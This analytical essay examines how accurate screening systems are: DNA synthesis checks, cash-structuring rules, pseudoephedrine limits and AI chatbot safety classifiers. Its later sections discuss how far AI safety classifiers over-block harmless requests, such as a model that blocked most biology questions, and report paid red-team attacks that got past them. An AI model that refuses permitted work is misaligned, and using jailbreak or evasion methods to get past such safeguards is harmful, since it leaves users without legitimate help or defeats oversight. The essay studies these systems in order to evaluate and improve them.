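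Customer checks work better for gene sellers than for hardware shops. Most buyers belong to a university or company that the seller can look up, many order repeatedly, and a scientist can usually explain what a gene is for. AI companies have begun to consider similar checks for users who want access to a model's more dangerous abilities. However, customer checks mainly establish that someone has a legitimate job, so they offer less protection against a qualified scientist with bad intentions.

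### Tests with known answers

No attack with mail-order DNA is publicly known, so companies have no confirmed offenders they could use to estimate what share of malicious buyers their screening catches. Researchers have to supply the test cases themselves, and two groups published worrying results in 2024 and 2025.

For *Evaluating the robustness of current nucleic acid synthesis screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2024) ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, with the FBI's approval. They disguised the orders using simple methods, and 36 of the companies sent what they had asked for, which is a sensitivity of about 5% to this kind of disguised order.

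The result does not mean that a terrorist would have a 95% chance of success. The shipments were legal and contained only pieces of a virus, and assembling a virus takes considerable skill. The buyers also meant no harm, so a company that had recognised the sequence, looked into the customers and found biosecurity researchers would have been right to think them harmless. The experiment therefore tests whether companies notice a disguised item much more clearly than it tests whether they can recognise a malicious buyer.

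*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) tested the screening software instead of the companies. The researchers used AI tools to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, such as toxins, on a computer. Screening programs that compare new sequences with known ones failed to detect many of these variants reliably. The researchers told the developers before publishing, and the developers patched the programs, which then caught, on average, about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work like the original proteins.

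The researchers never made the proteins, so they had to predict by computer which variants would still be harmful. If those predictions were poor, the 97% could be too high or too low. The figure also applies only to the patched tools and the design methods the researchers tried. Any company that hadn't installed the update remained as exposed as before.

Making software more sensitive can also produce more false alarms. If a patch raised the flag rate in the earlier example from 5% to 6%, reviewers would have 10,000 more orders to examine each year, nearly all from honest scientists. If the company then gave each order less time, reviewers could miss enough dangerous orders to cancel out the benefit of the patch.

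Still, the researchers in these tests knew which orders were dangerous, so they could count the ones the software missed. The developers could then change the software and run the same test again. Banks and chemical shops mostly lack tests like this.

### Mostly voluntary

Governments have been slow to require any of this. In 2024 the White House issued a framework under which federally funded scientists would have to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen. In May 2025 a new administration ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a replacement. The British government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024.

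The EU and the US have since considered making screening compulsory. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that included duties for DNA suppliers, and a bipartisan bill followed in the US Senate in early 2026. Neither was law at that point, and a company could generally skip screening entirely without breaking any rule.

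## What do offenders do once they learn what triggers suspicion?

Some DNA companies don't screen their orders, so a buyer who fears questions can go to one of them. Money launderers and makers of illegal drugs have had decades to find similar ways around controls, so more is known about how they respond. Some give up, some move to a bank or seller that watches less closely, and others change their methods so that they no longer raise suspicion.

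### When evasion is worth the trouble

Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school could choose pupils by counting their parents' books. This would work only until parents found out and bought books they didn't intend to read. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a game between two players. The school announces its rule, and each family decides whether to change what the school sees, knowing what the change will cost. The school wants to judge the family as it was before the change, and the family wants a place without spending too much to get it.

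A family will buy the books if they cost less than a place is worth. An offender who faces an imperfect detector can reason in the same way, and will change behaviour when

$$\text{cost of changing} < \text{drop in the chance of being flagged} \times \text{loss if flagged}$$

Suppose a flag would cost a launderer $50,000 on average, and splitting up deposits would lower the chance of being flagged from 90% to 30%. The launderer should then be willing to spend up to $30,000 on splitting them.

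People can often choose which signal to fake. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) models a case where some features take more effort to change than others, and people change whichever one improves their score most for the effort. The signals that are easiest to fake therefore become unreliable first. Altering the size of a deposit or inventing a cover story takes little effort, and rewording a request to a chatbot takes almost none, but a ten-year history of genuine trading is much harder to fake.

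Hardt and colleagues give the example of a spam message that links to malicious software. The spammer can get past a filter by deleting the link, but then the message no longer leads anyone to the software. The signals that stay useful longest are the parts of a crime that the offender can't leave out without giving up the crime.

The school can also plan for gaming. Say it wants children from homes with at least 100 books, and a place is worth the price of 50 books to any family. If it asks for 150, only families that already own more than 100 will find it worthwhile to buy the rest. The school gets the pupils it wanted, but a family with 110 books has to buy another 40 to prove that it qualifies. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls the average cost to deserving people the "social burden". A bank puts a similar burden on honest customers when it lowers its alarm threshold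 because it expects launderers to adapt. Those customers must then explain smaller deposits.

Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the system only a little and the estimates of their costs were partly wrong. However, the model assumes that the features, before any gaming, are enough to determine the right answer, and they often aren't when the question is what somebody intends. Planning for gaming can then restore only the accuracy that was possible without gaming. It also doesn't work for some kinds of rules. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) shows that some rules a computer could learn from examples become unlearnable once people respond to them, even if the costs of responding are very simple.

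Suppose the 100 launderers among the hypothetical bank's 1,000,000 customers learn what triggers its detector, and the detector's sensitivity falls from 90% to 30%. Honest customers don't change their behavior, so the bank still flags 9,999 of them, but it now flags only 30 launderers instead of 90. Its precision falls from about 0.9% to 0.3%, while total alerts fall only from 10,089 to 10,029. The bank is unlikely to notice a drop of 60 alerts, and it has no count of the 70 launderers it now misses.

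### Staying under $10,000

The best-known rule of this kind is the American requirement to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day. The threshold is public, so anyone can avoid a report by depositing $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Tuesday. Splitting a transaction into smaller ones to stay under a reporting threshold is called structuring.

Structuring is itself a federal crime. The government must show that a person split up the cash, knew that banks report larger amounts and meant to avoid the report. It doesn't have to show that the money came from crime. The Supreme Court ruled in 1994 that the government also had to prove the person knew structuring was illegal, but Congress then removed that requirement.

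Under the law, attempts to avoid reporting therefore become evidence. Officials at most of the law enforcement agencies that GAO interviewed for its 2024 review said criminals know about the $10,000 rule and try to avoid it. Many added that these attempts make criminals easier to detect in other ways. Financial institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of structuring in suspicious activity reports (SARs) in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023, and agencies opened such reports over 450,000 times a year through FinCEN's portal from 2019 to 2022.

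Structuring also made up 18% of alerts in 2017 at the Bank Policy Institute members that recorded alerts by type, and law enforcement followed up on 3,545 of the resulting SARs. The survey doesn't include the number of alerts those banks handled, but if it was half of the 16 million in the whole survey, about one structuring alert in 400 led to a follow-up.

This signal also flags honest people who want to avoid paperwork. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a report by the Treasury inspector general who oversees the IRS (TIGTA), examined a random sample of 301 investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014. In each, the government had seized money mainly because of structuring, using civil forfeiture, which allows it to take property without convicting the owner. Auditors could determine where the money came from in 278 cases. In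 252 of those (91%), they found no evidence of an illegal source or of any illegal activity besides the structuring and, in some cases, tax violations.

How often the agents were right depends on what they were supposed to be detecting:

| What counts as a correct suspicion | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The owner knew that large cash transactions required a form, and admitted staying under $10,000 | 141 of 229 owners interviewed | 62% |
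| The money was linked to another crime, or investigators identified a tax violation | 47 of 278 | 17% |
| The money had an illegal source or was part of another illegal activity | 26 of 278 | 9% |

The pattern of deposits was therefore fairly good evidence that someone meant to avoid the report, but poor evidence of a criminal enterprise, which the IRS's seizure programme was meant to find. Most of the people affected ran cash-heavy businesses, such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations. Some said their insurance limited how much cash they could carry. Others wanted to avoid bank fees or the "hassle" of the form, or said a bank employee had advised them to stay under $10,000.

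The 9% may understate how often structuring hides a crime. Some prosecutors encouraged quick seizures and negotiated settlements, so agents may have missed crimes they didn't look for. The sample also excludes structurers whom the government pursued mainly for drugs or fraud. But agents had already picked these cases as worth a seizure, so the share could well be even lower among a bank's raw alerts for structuring.

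The owners had little chance to explain before the seizures. Auditors reviewed the supporting papers for 235 seizures and found evidence in only six that agents had first considered interviewing the owner. Of the 54 owners who later gave what TIGTA considered reasonable explanations, the files record that only 11 had their explanations considered or checked. In 231 of the cases where the money was legally obtained, auditors also found no tax violation. The owners in those cases forfeited $17.1 million.

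The IRS replied, correctly, that the law applies even if the money was earned legally. It had already announced in October 2014 that it would stop seizing legally earned money for structuring except in exceptional circumstances. The number of investigations with such seizures fell from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 in fiscal 2015.

These cases also suggest that innocent people react to a rule. Suppose an extra 0.5% of the hypothetical bank's honest customers start making deposits that set off the detector, because they want to avoid a form. The false-positive rate rises from 1% to 1.5%, and the bank flags about 15,000 honest customers instead of 10,000. If sensitivity has also fallen to 30%, precision drops to 0.2%.

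### Buying the limit, many times over

Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant in ordinary cold medicine and the main ingredient in methamphetamine made in the United States. States tried several ways of separating buyers with colds from buyers making methamphetamine. Oklahoma began in 2004 by moving the medicine behind the pharmacy counter, checking buyers' identity and recording every sale. More than 30 other states had passed similar laws by the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress limited each customer to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams a month.

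These limits seemed to work at first. According to GAO's *Drug Control* (2013), police reported over 24,000 methamphetamine "lab incidents" in 2004, a count that includes dump sites and seized equipment as well as working labs. By 2007 the count had fallen to about 7,000, and officials mainly credited the sales restrictions. But by 2010 it had risen to more than 15,000.

Officials gave two reasons for this rise. Drug makers had found a way to produce small batches with less pseudoephedrine, and they had started "smurfing", which means recruiting many people to buy the legal maximum each. Each purchase looked the same as one by somebody with a cold. The recruits included students, homeless people and the elderly. A box that cost $7 or less in a pharmacy could sell for $30 to $100, so smurfing was profitable.

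Some states then linked pharmacies' records electronically, so that the system could block a sale to anyone who had reached the limit at another shop. In 2011 the main system blocked about 435,000 purchases in 11 states, or one for every 36 it allowed. That figure is a poor measure of how many drug makers it stopped, because people can go over the limit for innocent reasons, and a smurf who stays within the limit is never blocked.

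The three states that had used tracking longest did not keep their early gains:

| | Tracking began | Lab incidents, 2004 | 2007 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | 2008 | 622 | 310 | 1,359 |
| Oklahoma | 2006 | 914 | 114 | 880 |
| Tennessee | 2006 | 2,369 | 603 | 2,153 |
| United States | – | over 24,000 | about 7,000 | over 15,000 |

Lab incidents in all three states grew faster than the national total between 2007 and 2010. States with a growing problem had more reason to adopt tracking, so this doesn't mean that tracking made the problem worse. Many of the new labs were tiny, so twice as many labs doesn't imply twice as much of the drug. Still, GAO concluded that electronic tracking had not reduced lab incidents.

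In 2012 a routine traffic stop led Tennessee police to a ring of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false identities over nine months to buy over 664 grams of pseudoephedrine. They had bought the maximum allowed with every identity, and the tracking system had blocked only one purchase.

Blocking also removed a source of evidence, which its designers may not have expected. Before the switch, police in Tennessee and Indiana could use the records to find people who had bought more than the limit, an offence that could justify a search warrant. Under blocking, offenders could no longer exceed the limit under a single identity, so police could no longer find them this way. Officials in both states said that investigations had become slower and took more work.

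Oregon and Mississippi went further and required a prescription. GAO estimated that the requirement cut Oregon's rate of lab incidents by more than 90% after adjusting for other factors. Two earlier studies had found no such effect, which GAO attributed to differences in method and data. The raw figures are hard to interpret because incidents also fell by 76% to 94% from 2005 to 2011 in Oregon's neighbours, which had no prescription rule. Mississippi's incidents fell by 66% from their peak, but they also fell by more than half in several neighbouring states. In addition, federal money for cleaning up labs ran out for part of 2011, which gave police less reason to report the labs they found.

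Ordinary patients bore part of the burden. Sales of pseudoephedrine products in Mississippi, excluding Walmart's, fell from about 749,000 units in 2009 to 191,000 in 2011. Some of the lost sales would have been to illegal drug makers, and others to people with colds, who found a substitute, did without or bought the medicine in another state. The figures don't show how much of the drop came from each group.

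### Going elsewhere

Displacement is the movement of offenders from a monitored channel to an unmonitored one. When police in Oregon could trace the pseudoephedrine found at a lab, it had always come from a neighbouring state. People with Mississippi identity documents made more than 172,000 pseudoephedrine purchases in nearby states after those states had joined the tracking system, though many of these may have been for colds. Arkansas and Alabama responded by barring their pharmacies from selling it to most Mississippi residents without a prescription.

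A state can't do much about production abroad. The US Drug Enforcement Administration estimated that Mexican trafficking organisations made about 80% of the methamphetamine that Americans consumed, and the drug remained widely available in Oregon after the labs had nearly disappeared. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker studied a prescription-only law and found no evidence that it affected the price of methamphetamine, which should have risen if the law had made the drug scarce. They concluded that such laws can reduce the number of small labs but probably don't affect use much, because production may move out of state.

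An earlier crackdown did create a temporary shortage. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, studied a government effort against suppliers of methamphetamine ingredients in mid-1995. The drug's price tripled, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, and use among people arrested fell by 55%. But the price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests had nearly returned to their old levels within eighteen months.

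Halving hospital admissions, even for a few months, is a substantial benefit, but it would be hard to repeat. Dobkin and Nicosia attributed the success to a highly concentrated supply of ingredients, in a passage quoted by the blog post *It's hard to change a market*. Offenders need time to replace suppliers when their trade depends on only a few, but they can switch much more easily when they buy from thousands of pharmacies.

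The evidence of displacement between banks is weaker, because nobody can count laundered money the way police count labs. In the TD Bank case, according to the US Justice Department, one launderer had also used other banks but favoured TD because its policies were the most permissive. The launderer's network deposited large amounts of cash openly, with no need for structuring, because TD's staff left the depositor's name off the required reports. Stricter policies at the other banks apparently moved the money without stopping it. We can't tell from one case how common this is, or how many launderers found no lax bank and gave up.

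Honest customers also leave banks. GAO cites a 2021 survey by a federal banking agency in which people without a bank account gave privacy as their third most common reason for not having one. If honest people who dislike surveillance move to cash or less regulated services, launderers there will be mixed in with more honest users.

### Should the rules be secret?

The obvious defence against evasion is to hide the rules. A launderer who doesn't know which deposits look suspicious can't easily avoid making them. This is why European officials keep part of their list of warning signs for explosives purchases confidential, and why TIGTA blacked out parts of its published report that could help people get around the law.

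Hardt and colleagues argue that keeping rules secret is not a robust solution, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the results. Suppose a launderer knows only that the alarm threshold is below $20,000 and can see whether each deposit triggers the alarm. By starting at $10,000 and halving the remaining range each time, the launderer can find the threshold to within $100 in eight deposits. Staff can also reveal a rule, as some tellers apparently did by advising customers to stay under $10,000. Even TIGTA's report lists common patterns in the seizure papers, such as deposits of between $9,000 and $10,000 or on consecutive days, directly below a redacted passage.

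Hiding the outcome of each attempt may matter more than hiding the rule, because offenders can find the threshold by trial and error only if they know which attempts raised suspicion. A pharmacy that refuses a sale reveals this at once, whereas a bank that files a suspicious activity report must not tell the customer. A launderer whose account stays open therefore can't tell whether the bank noticed nothing or has already filed a report.

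Publishing a rule can deter people, lets honest people adjust their behaviour or complain that the rule is unfair, and lets outsiders check whether it works. But people may still not understand a published rule. Of the property owners whose interviews TIGTA reviewed, 59 of 229 didn't know that cash transactions above $10,000 required a form. In 37% of the seizure papers, customers had split more than $10,000 within a single day, apparently unaware that the bank would add the amounts together and report them anyway.

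A firm can also publish part of its policy. It might announce that it asks about the source of large cash deposits, without saying how large. It could vary the threshold at random, so that no deposit is certain to avoid scrutiny. Secrecy seems most justified for details that are easy to evade and of little use to honest people. Publishing a rule does no harm if offenders can satisfy it only by giving up the offence.

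### Why a useful detector can look useless

Police and regulators often reply to critics that screening is worthwhile even when everyone knows how to evade it, because it makes offending harder and catches careless offenders. Both effects are real, but the usual statistics don't measure how much harder offending becomes.

Suppose the hypothetical bank's 100 launderers learn about its detector. Forty decide that laundering is no longer worth the trouble and stop. Another 40 find a method that the detector always misses. The remaining 20 don't change their methods, and the bank flags 18 of them. The detector's sensitivity is now 18 out of 60, or 30%. It still flags about 10,000 honest customers, so its precision has fallen from 0.9% to 0.18%. The detector is much worse by both measures, even though the number of launderers has fallen by 40%, because neither measure counts the 40 who stopped.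 The bank can't observe them either.

The same figures would look nearly as bad if the 40 had moved to another bank, and society would have gained very little. To tell whether they stopped or moved, an outsider has to look at the crime itself. Dobkin and Nicosia could do this because drugs have a price, which rises when they become scarce. A similar test for money laundering would use the fee that launderers charge their clients. The fee should go up if controls work, but soon fall back if launderers have found a new route.

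The value of catching careless offenders depends on who they are. A careless offender can be dangerous, and may lead police to more careful associates. But the easiest people to catch may also have the least to hide. In 29% of the seizure papers that TIGTA reviewed, the owner had made some cash transactions above $10,000, which someone determined to avoid a report would be unlikely to do. A firm that counts only how many people it catches can't tell whether they are serious offenders or shopkeepers with little to hide.

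### Learning from the ones who got caught

Evasion also biases the data that firms use to build their next detector. A model learns what offenders look like from past cases, and most of those cases involve people whom an earlier detector caught.

Suppose half of all launderers use an old method, which a bank detects 90% of the time, and half use a new one, which it detects 10% of the time. Of every 100 launderers, the bank catches 45 who use the old method and five who use the new one. It trains a model on these 50 cases, and the model detects 95% of launderers who use the old method but only 5% of those who use the new one. By the time the bank has installed the model, 80% of launderers are using the new method.

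| | Old method | New method | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launderers in the bank's past cases | 90% | 10% | 86% |
| Launderers now using the bank | 20% | 80% | 23% |

The model catches 23% of launderers, but the bank estimates 86% because it tests the model on past cases held back from training. The old detector selected all of those cases, so adding more of the same kind won't reveal the error. Retraining every month helps only if the bank catches the new laundering method often enough for it to appear in the data.

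To correct this, a firm needs cases that its detector didn't find. A traffic stop exposed the Tennessee smurfing ring, for example, and investigators could then see what more than 70 false identities looked like in the tracking records. Informants, victims' complaints and police investigations that began elsewhere can also provide such cases. So can testers who try to get past the detector, as researchers did with disguised DNA orders. These sources have biases too, since informants know only some criminals and testers think of only some tricks. But they may reveal methods that the detector misses, and the firm can give such cases extra weight in training because each probably represents many others like it.

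## How precise can a classifier of chatbot conversations be?

A chatbot company seldom finds out which of its users meant harm, so it has few confirmed cases for training a detector. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead has a language model write training examples from a list of rules about what Claude may help with. In tests on real traffic in December 2025, a system trained this way flagged about one request in 2,000 for refusal. Requests from people trying to build weapons are probably much rarer than that. If they made up one request in a million, at most one refusal in 500 would stop such a person.

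### What companies run

Content classifiers check what users ask and what the model answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair that guard Claude against helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One checks the user's prompt, and the other keeps checking the answer as Claude writes it and can stop it at any point. Both were trained using a "constitution" that lists permitted and restricted topics. For instance, Claude may explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals.

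A probe is a much smaller classifier that takes as input a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads and writes. The model computes these anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a simple probe on a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

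Companies also run systems that look for users who may hurt themselves or others. These are the closest to intent classifiers, because they are designed to infer what a person is planning.

Most published error rates are for detecting harmful content. In the data that Cunningham and colleagues used, each exchange (a user's messages and the model's answers) is labelled by whether it contains harmful content that Claude should refuse. A toxicologist and a poisoner who type the same words get the same label, so the classifier can be correct when it refuses an innocent person's request. Its error rates measure how well it applies Anthropic's rules, not how many of the people it refuses mean harm.

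### From 44% to 0.05%

Sharma and colleagues' first prototype was very hard to break, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. They then built a more selective version that covered only chemical weapons. On 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, it raised the share that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points. That is only about 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 points. When they applied the same method to the prototype's broader rules, it refused about 1.74% of traffic, so the refusal rate depends a good deal on how many topics the rules cover.

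Cunningham and colleagues tested the January 2026 version in a month-long shadow deployment, in which the system judges real traffic but doesn't act on its judgements. It would have refused 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents this as an 87% drop from the original system. However, the original system's 0.38 was an increase in refused conversations, not queries. A conversation can contain many queries, each with its own chance of a refusal, so some of the drop may come from the change of unit. The two systems also covered different topics and guarded different models.

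Cunningham and colleagues compare four designs more fairly by reporting them all in the same unit. They measured robustness by paying people to attack each system. They call an attack method a "high-risk vulnerability" if it gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Production queries refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) |
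|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, prompts and answers judged separately | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 150 |
| Two stages | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 28 |
| Two stages with a probe (final version) | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5 |

By this measure, the final design refused about a third less often than the earlier one, though two intermediate systems refused even less. The final design's large improvement over the earlier one was its lower cost.

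The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the last three systems. If the final version were as robust as the two-stage system without a probe, testers making 198,000 attempts would have found at most one vulnerability about half the time. The evidence that the final version beats the earlier design is stronger but not conclusive, since a system no better than that design would have done as well about one time in nine.

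These rates count successful methods per attempt, and one successful method can get many questions answered, so they aren't sensitivities either. Sharma and colleagues came closer to measuring sensitivity when they tested attack attempts that weren't in the classifiers' training data. The model refused 95% of these with the classifiers and 14% without them.

Any classifier can reach a low refusal rate if its owner raises the threshold far enough. In most of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot transcripts. The more important number is how many dangerous requests get through at that threshold, and nobody can measure that on real traffic without knowing which requests are dangerous.

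### How the cascade works

A classifier cascade runs a cheap detector on everything and an expensive one only on what the cheap one finds suspicious. For every million exchanges, Anthropic's final system works like this:

1. The probe scores all 1,000,000 exchanges as Claude writes its answers.
2. It passes about 945,000 of them, and nothing further happens.
3. It escalates the other 55,000, or 5.5%, to a larger classifier, a specially trained version of one of Anthropic's smaller models.
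4. The system averages the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight.
5. If the average is above a threshold, the system refuses. This happens about 500 times.

Only one escalated exchange in 110 therefore ends in a refusal. The probe can raise so many false alarms because users never notice them. Anthropic compares the arrangement to an employee who passes a doubtful request to a manager instead of turning the customer away. The whole system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

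A second signal helps most when it adds information the first lacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attempted attacks, the probe's scores were less correlated with the larger classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' scores were with each other. This helps explain why the pair catches more attacks than either does alone. Precision, though, depends mainly on whether both detectors wrongly flag the same innocent exchanges, which a correlation among attacks doesn't measure.

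The cascade's better second classifier cannot catch any dangerous exchange among the 945,000 that the probe lets through. If the probe escalated 95% of dangerous exchanges and the second stage refused 95% of those, the system would stop only about 90%. Anthropic's second stage also classifies the same exchange as the probe, more accurately but without any further information about the user, whereas a bank's analyst can open the customer's file.

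### How many refusals could be right?

Precision can't exceed the base rate divided by the flag rate, as the first section showed. At a flag rate of 0.05%, the system refuses 5,000 of every 10 million exchanges. If one exchange in a million is malicious, those 10 million include only ten malicious ones. Even if the system catches all ten, only 0.2% of the exchanges it refuses are malicious.

| Share of exchanges that are malicious (assumed) | Highest possible precision among the 5.5% escalated | Highest possible precision among the 0.05% refused |
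|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0002% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.002% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 20% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | No limit, but the system misses at least half |

The true base rate is unpublished, and Anthropic may not know it. It depends heavily on who counts as malicious. People who break chatbots' safeguards for fun probably far outnumber people who want a chemical weapon. Counting the hobbyists as malicious could move the answer down several rows of the table.

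The same refusals can be much more precise as judgements of content than as judgements of intent. Suppose that 2,000 of the 5,000 refused exchanges ask for something the rules forbid, and that ten come from people planning an attack. The precision is then 40% for forbidden content and 0.2% for malicious intent. Anthropic can reasonably defend all 2,000 refusals, because the rules restrict the information whoever asks for it. But if it treated the 2,000 users as suspects, it would be wrong about 1,990 of them.

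Anthropic's announcements tend to blur the difference between the refusal rate on harmless queries and the rate on all queries. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the technical paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. The two rates would be almost equal in absolute terms, because nearly all queries are harmless, but they measure different things. If every refusal were correct, the refusal rate on harmless queries would be zero and the overall rate would still be 0.05%.

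### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

A company that fears a catastrophe may accept far more false alarms than this. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a model with much stronger skills in biology and hacking, guarded by much broader classifiers. When a classifier fires, a weaker Claude model answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A session may include dozens of exchanges, so that figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05%.

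Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests it considers probably harmless. With this "safety margin", a request has to look clearly safe to get through, so an attacker who slightly evades the classifier gains only something harmless. The company also added a classifier that stopped one newly reported way around the safeguards in over 99% of cases but flagged more routine coding. This change raised sensitivity to that kind of attack and probably lowered precision.

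At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions, including ones about people's own lab results. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a rewritten constitution and new training data had cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. If the new classifier still catches every dangerous request, at least 85% of the earlier fallbacks were false alarms, and the highest possible precision has risen almost sevenfold. Anthropic says only that it checked that the classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research.

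Flags may also fall because the rules changed. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that people using its coding tool can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity classifiers, and elsewhere calls this 60% fewer false positives. Part of the reason is that the company now lets the model search for software vulnerabilities. Blocking such a search used to be correct but now counts as a mistake, so this part of the fall doesn't reflect better detection. The classifiers for Fable 5.1 were still more likely to fire than those for Opus 5, a less capable model, because Anthropic had again chosen a wider margin.

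### Counting people in distress

OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, has published something close to a base rate, though for distress rather than malice. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these estimates:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
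| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also covers implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applies the user percentages to about 800 million weekly users, which gives roughly 1.2 million people a week showing signs of suicidal planning and 560,000 showing signs of psychosis or mania.

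OpenAI warns that the conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the numbers considerably. Bayes' rule shows how. If we know a detector's flag rate and its errors, we can work back to the base rate:

$$\text{base rate} = \frac{\text{flag rate} - \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{sensitivity} - \text{false-positive rate}}$$

Suppose a detector flags 0.15% of users and catches 80% of those at risk. If it wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else, the true share at risk is 0.125%, or a million people a week. If it wrongly flags 0.1%, the share is 0.063%, or half a million. Wrongly flagging one more user in 2,000 therefore halves the estimate. OpenAI's post doesn't give the error rates behind its estimates, so readers can't make this correction.

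OpenAI adds in a footnote that catching a useful share of unsafe conversations means accepting some false positives, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. Its problem is easier than Anthropic's in two respects. Signs of suicidal planning appear in 0.15% of users, so they must be far more common than weapons plots. If a detector flagged 0.3% of users, half of its flags could in principle be correct. People in distress also have less reason to hide it than somebody planning a crime. OpenAI doesn't estimate in this post how many users show signs of planning to hurt others.

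### Remembering earlier conversations

A company can spot some plans only by looking at several conversations together. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about worrying things a user said earlier. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a serious safety concern arises. A question about knives may look more worrying if the user wrote two days earlier about wanting to hurt a relative.

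This adds a new kind of evidence, which neither stage of Anthropic's cascade does. OpenAI reports that in tests spanning several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. Within single long conversations, the gains were 16% and 50%, respectively. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean that the share of safe responses rose from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI also built these tests from difficult, high-risk scenarios, so they provide little evidence of how often the system mistakes a harmless person for a dangerous or at-risk one.

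OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the summaries. Graders gave the summaries 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary could do more damage than a single false alarm, because it can make several later questions look suspicious. Those suspicions would seem to support one another even though they all came from one mistake. OpenAI has so far limited the method to self-harm and harm to others, and says it may explore using it for biology and hacking.

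### Google's probes and ordinary programmers

Google has published separate error rates for ordinary users and for people with a professional reason to ask alarming questions. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and compared them with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they asked to classify each prompt.

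| | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms on harmless security conversations of several turns | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The probe flags short attack prompts about 130 times as often as ordinary coding, but only 14 times as often as harmless security questions. It is good at detecting conversations about hacking but much less good at distinguishing attackers from defenders.

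Even so, ordinary coding prompts can cause most of the false alarms. If a million prompts included 10,000 harmless security questions and ten attacks, and the rest were ordinary coding, the probe would flag about 670 of the security questions, 6,900 of the ordinary prompts and nine of the attacks. Its precision would be about 0.1%, assuming the error rates from Google's tests held in real use.

Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds with this in mind. They gave false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks, and 25 times the weight of false alarms on security questions. These weights apply to error rates, not to individual errors. If one prompt in 100,000 is an attack, raising the false-positive rate by one percentage point adds 1,000 false alarms per 100,000 prompts, while missing another ten per cent of attacks adds a tenth of a missed attack. Google's weights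 treat these two changes as equally bad, so they in effect count one missed attack as equal to 10,000 false alarms.

Google also tried a cascade in which the probe decided the clear cases and sent the rest, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade had a lower weighted error than either detector alone, although the error bars were wide. At another setting, it cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and still had a lower error. Anthropic and Google arrived at much the same design, which is reasonable evidence that it saves money. Neither company has reported what share of the people it flags in production intended harm.

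### Why test scores flatter detectors

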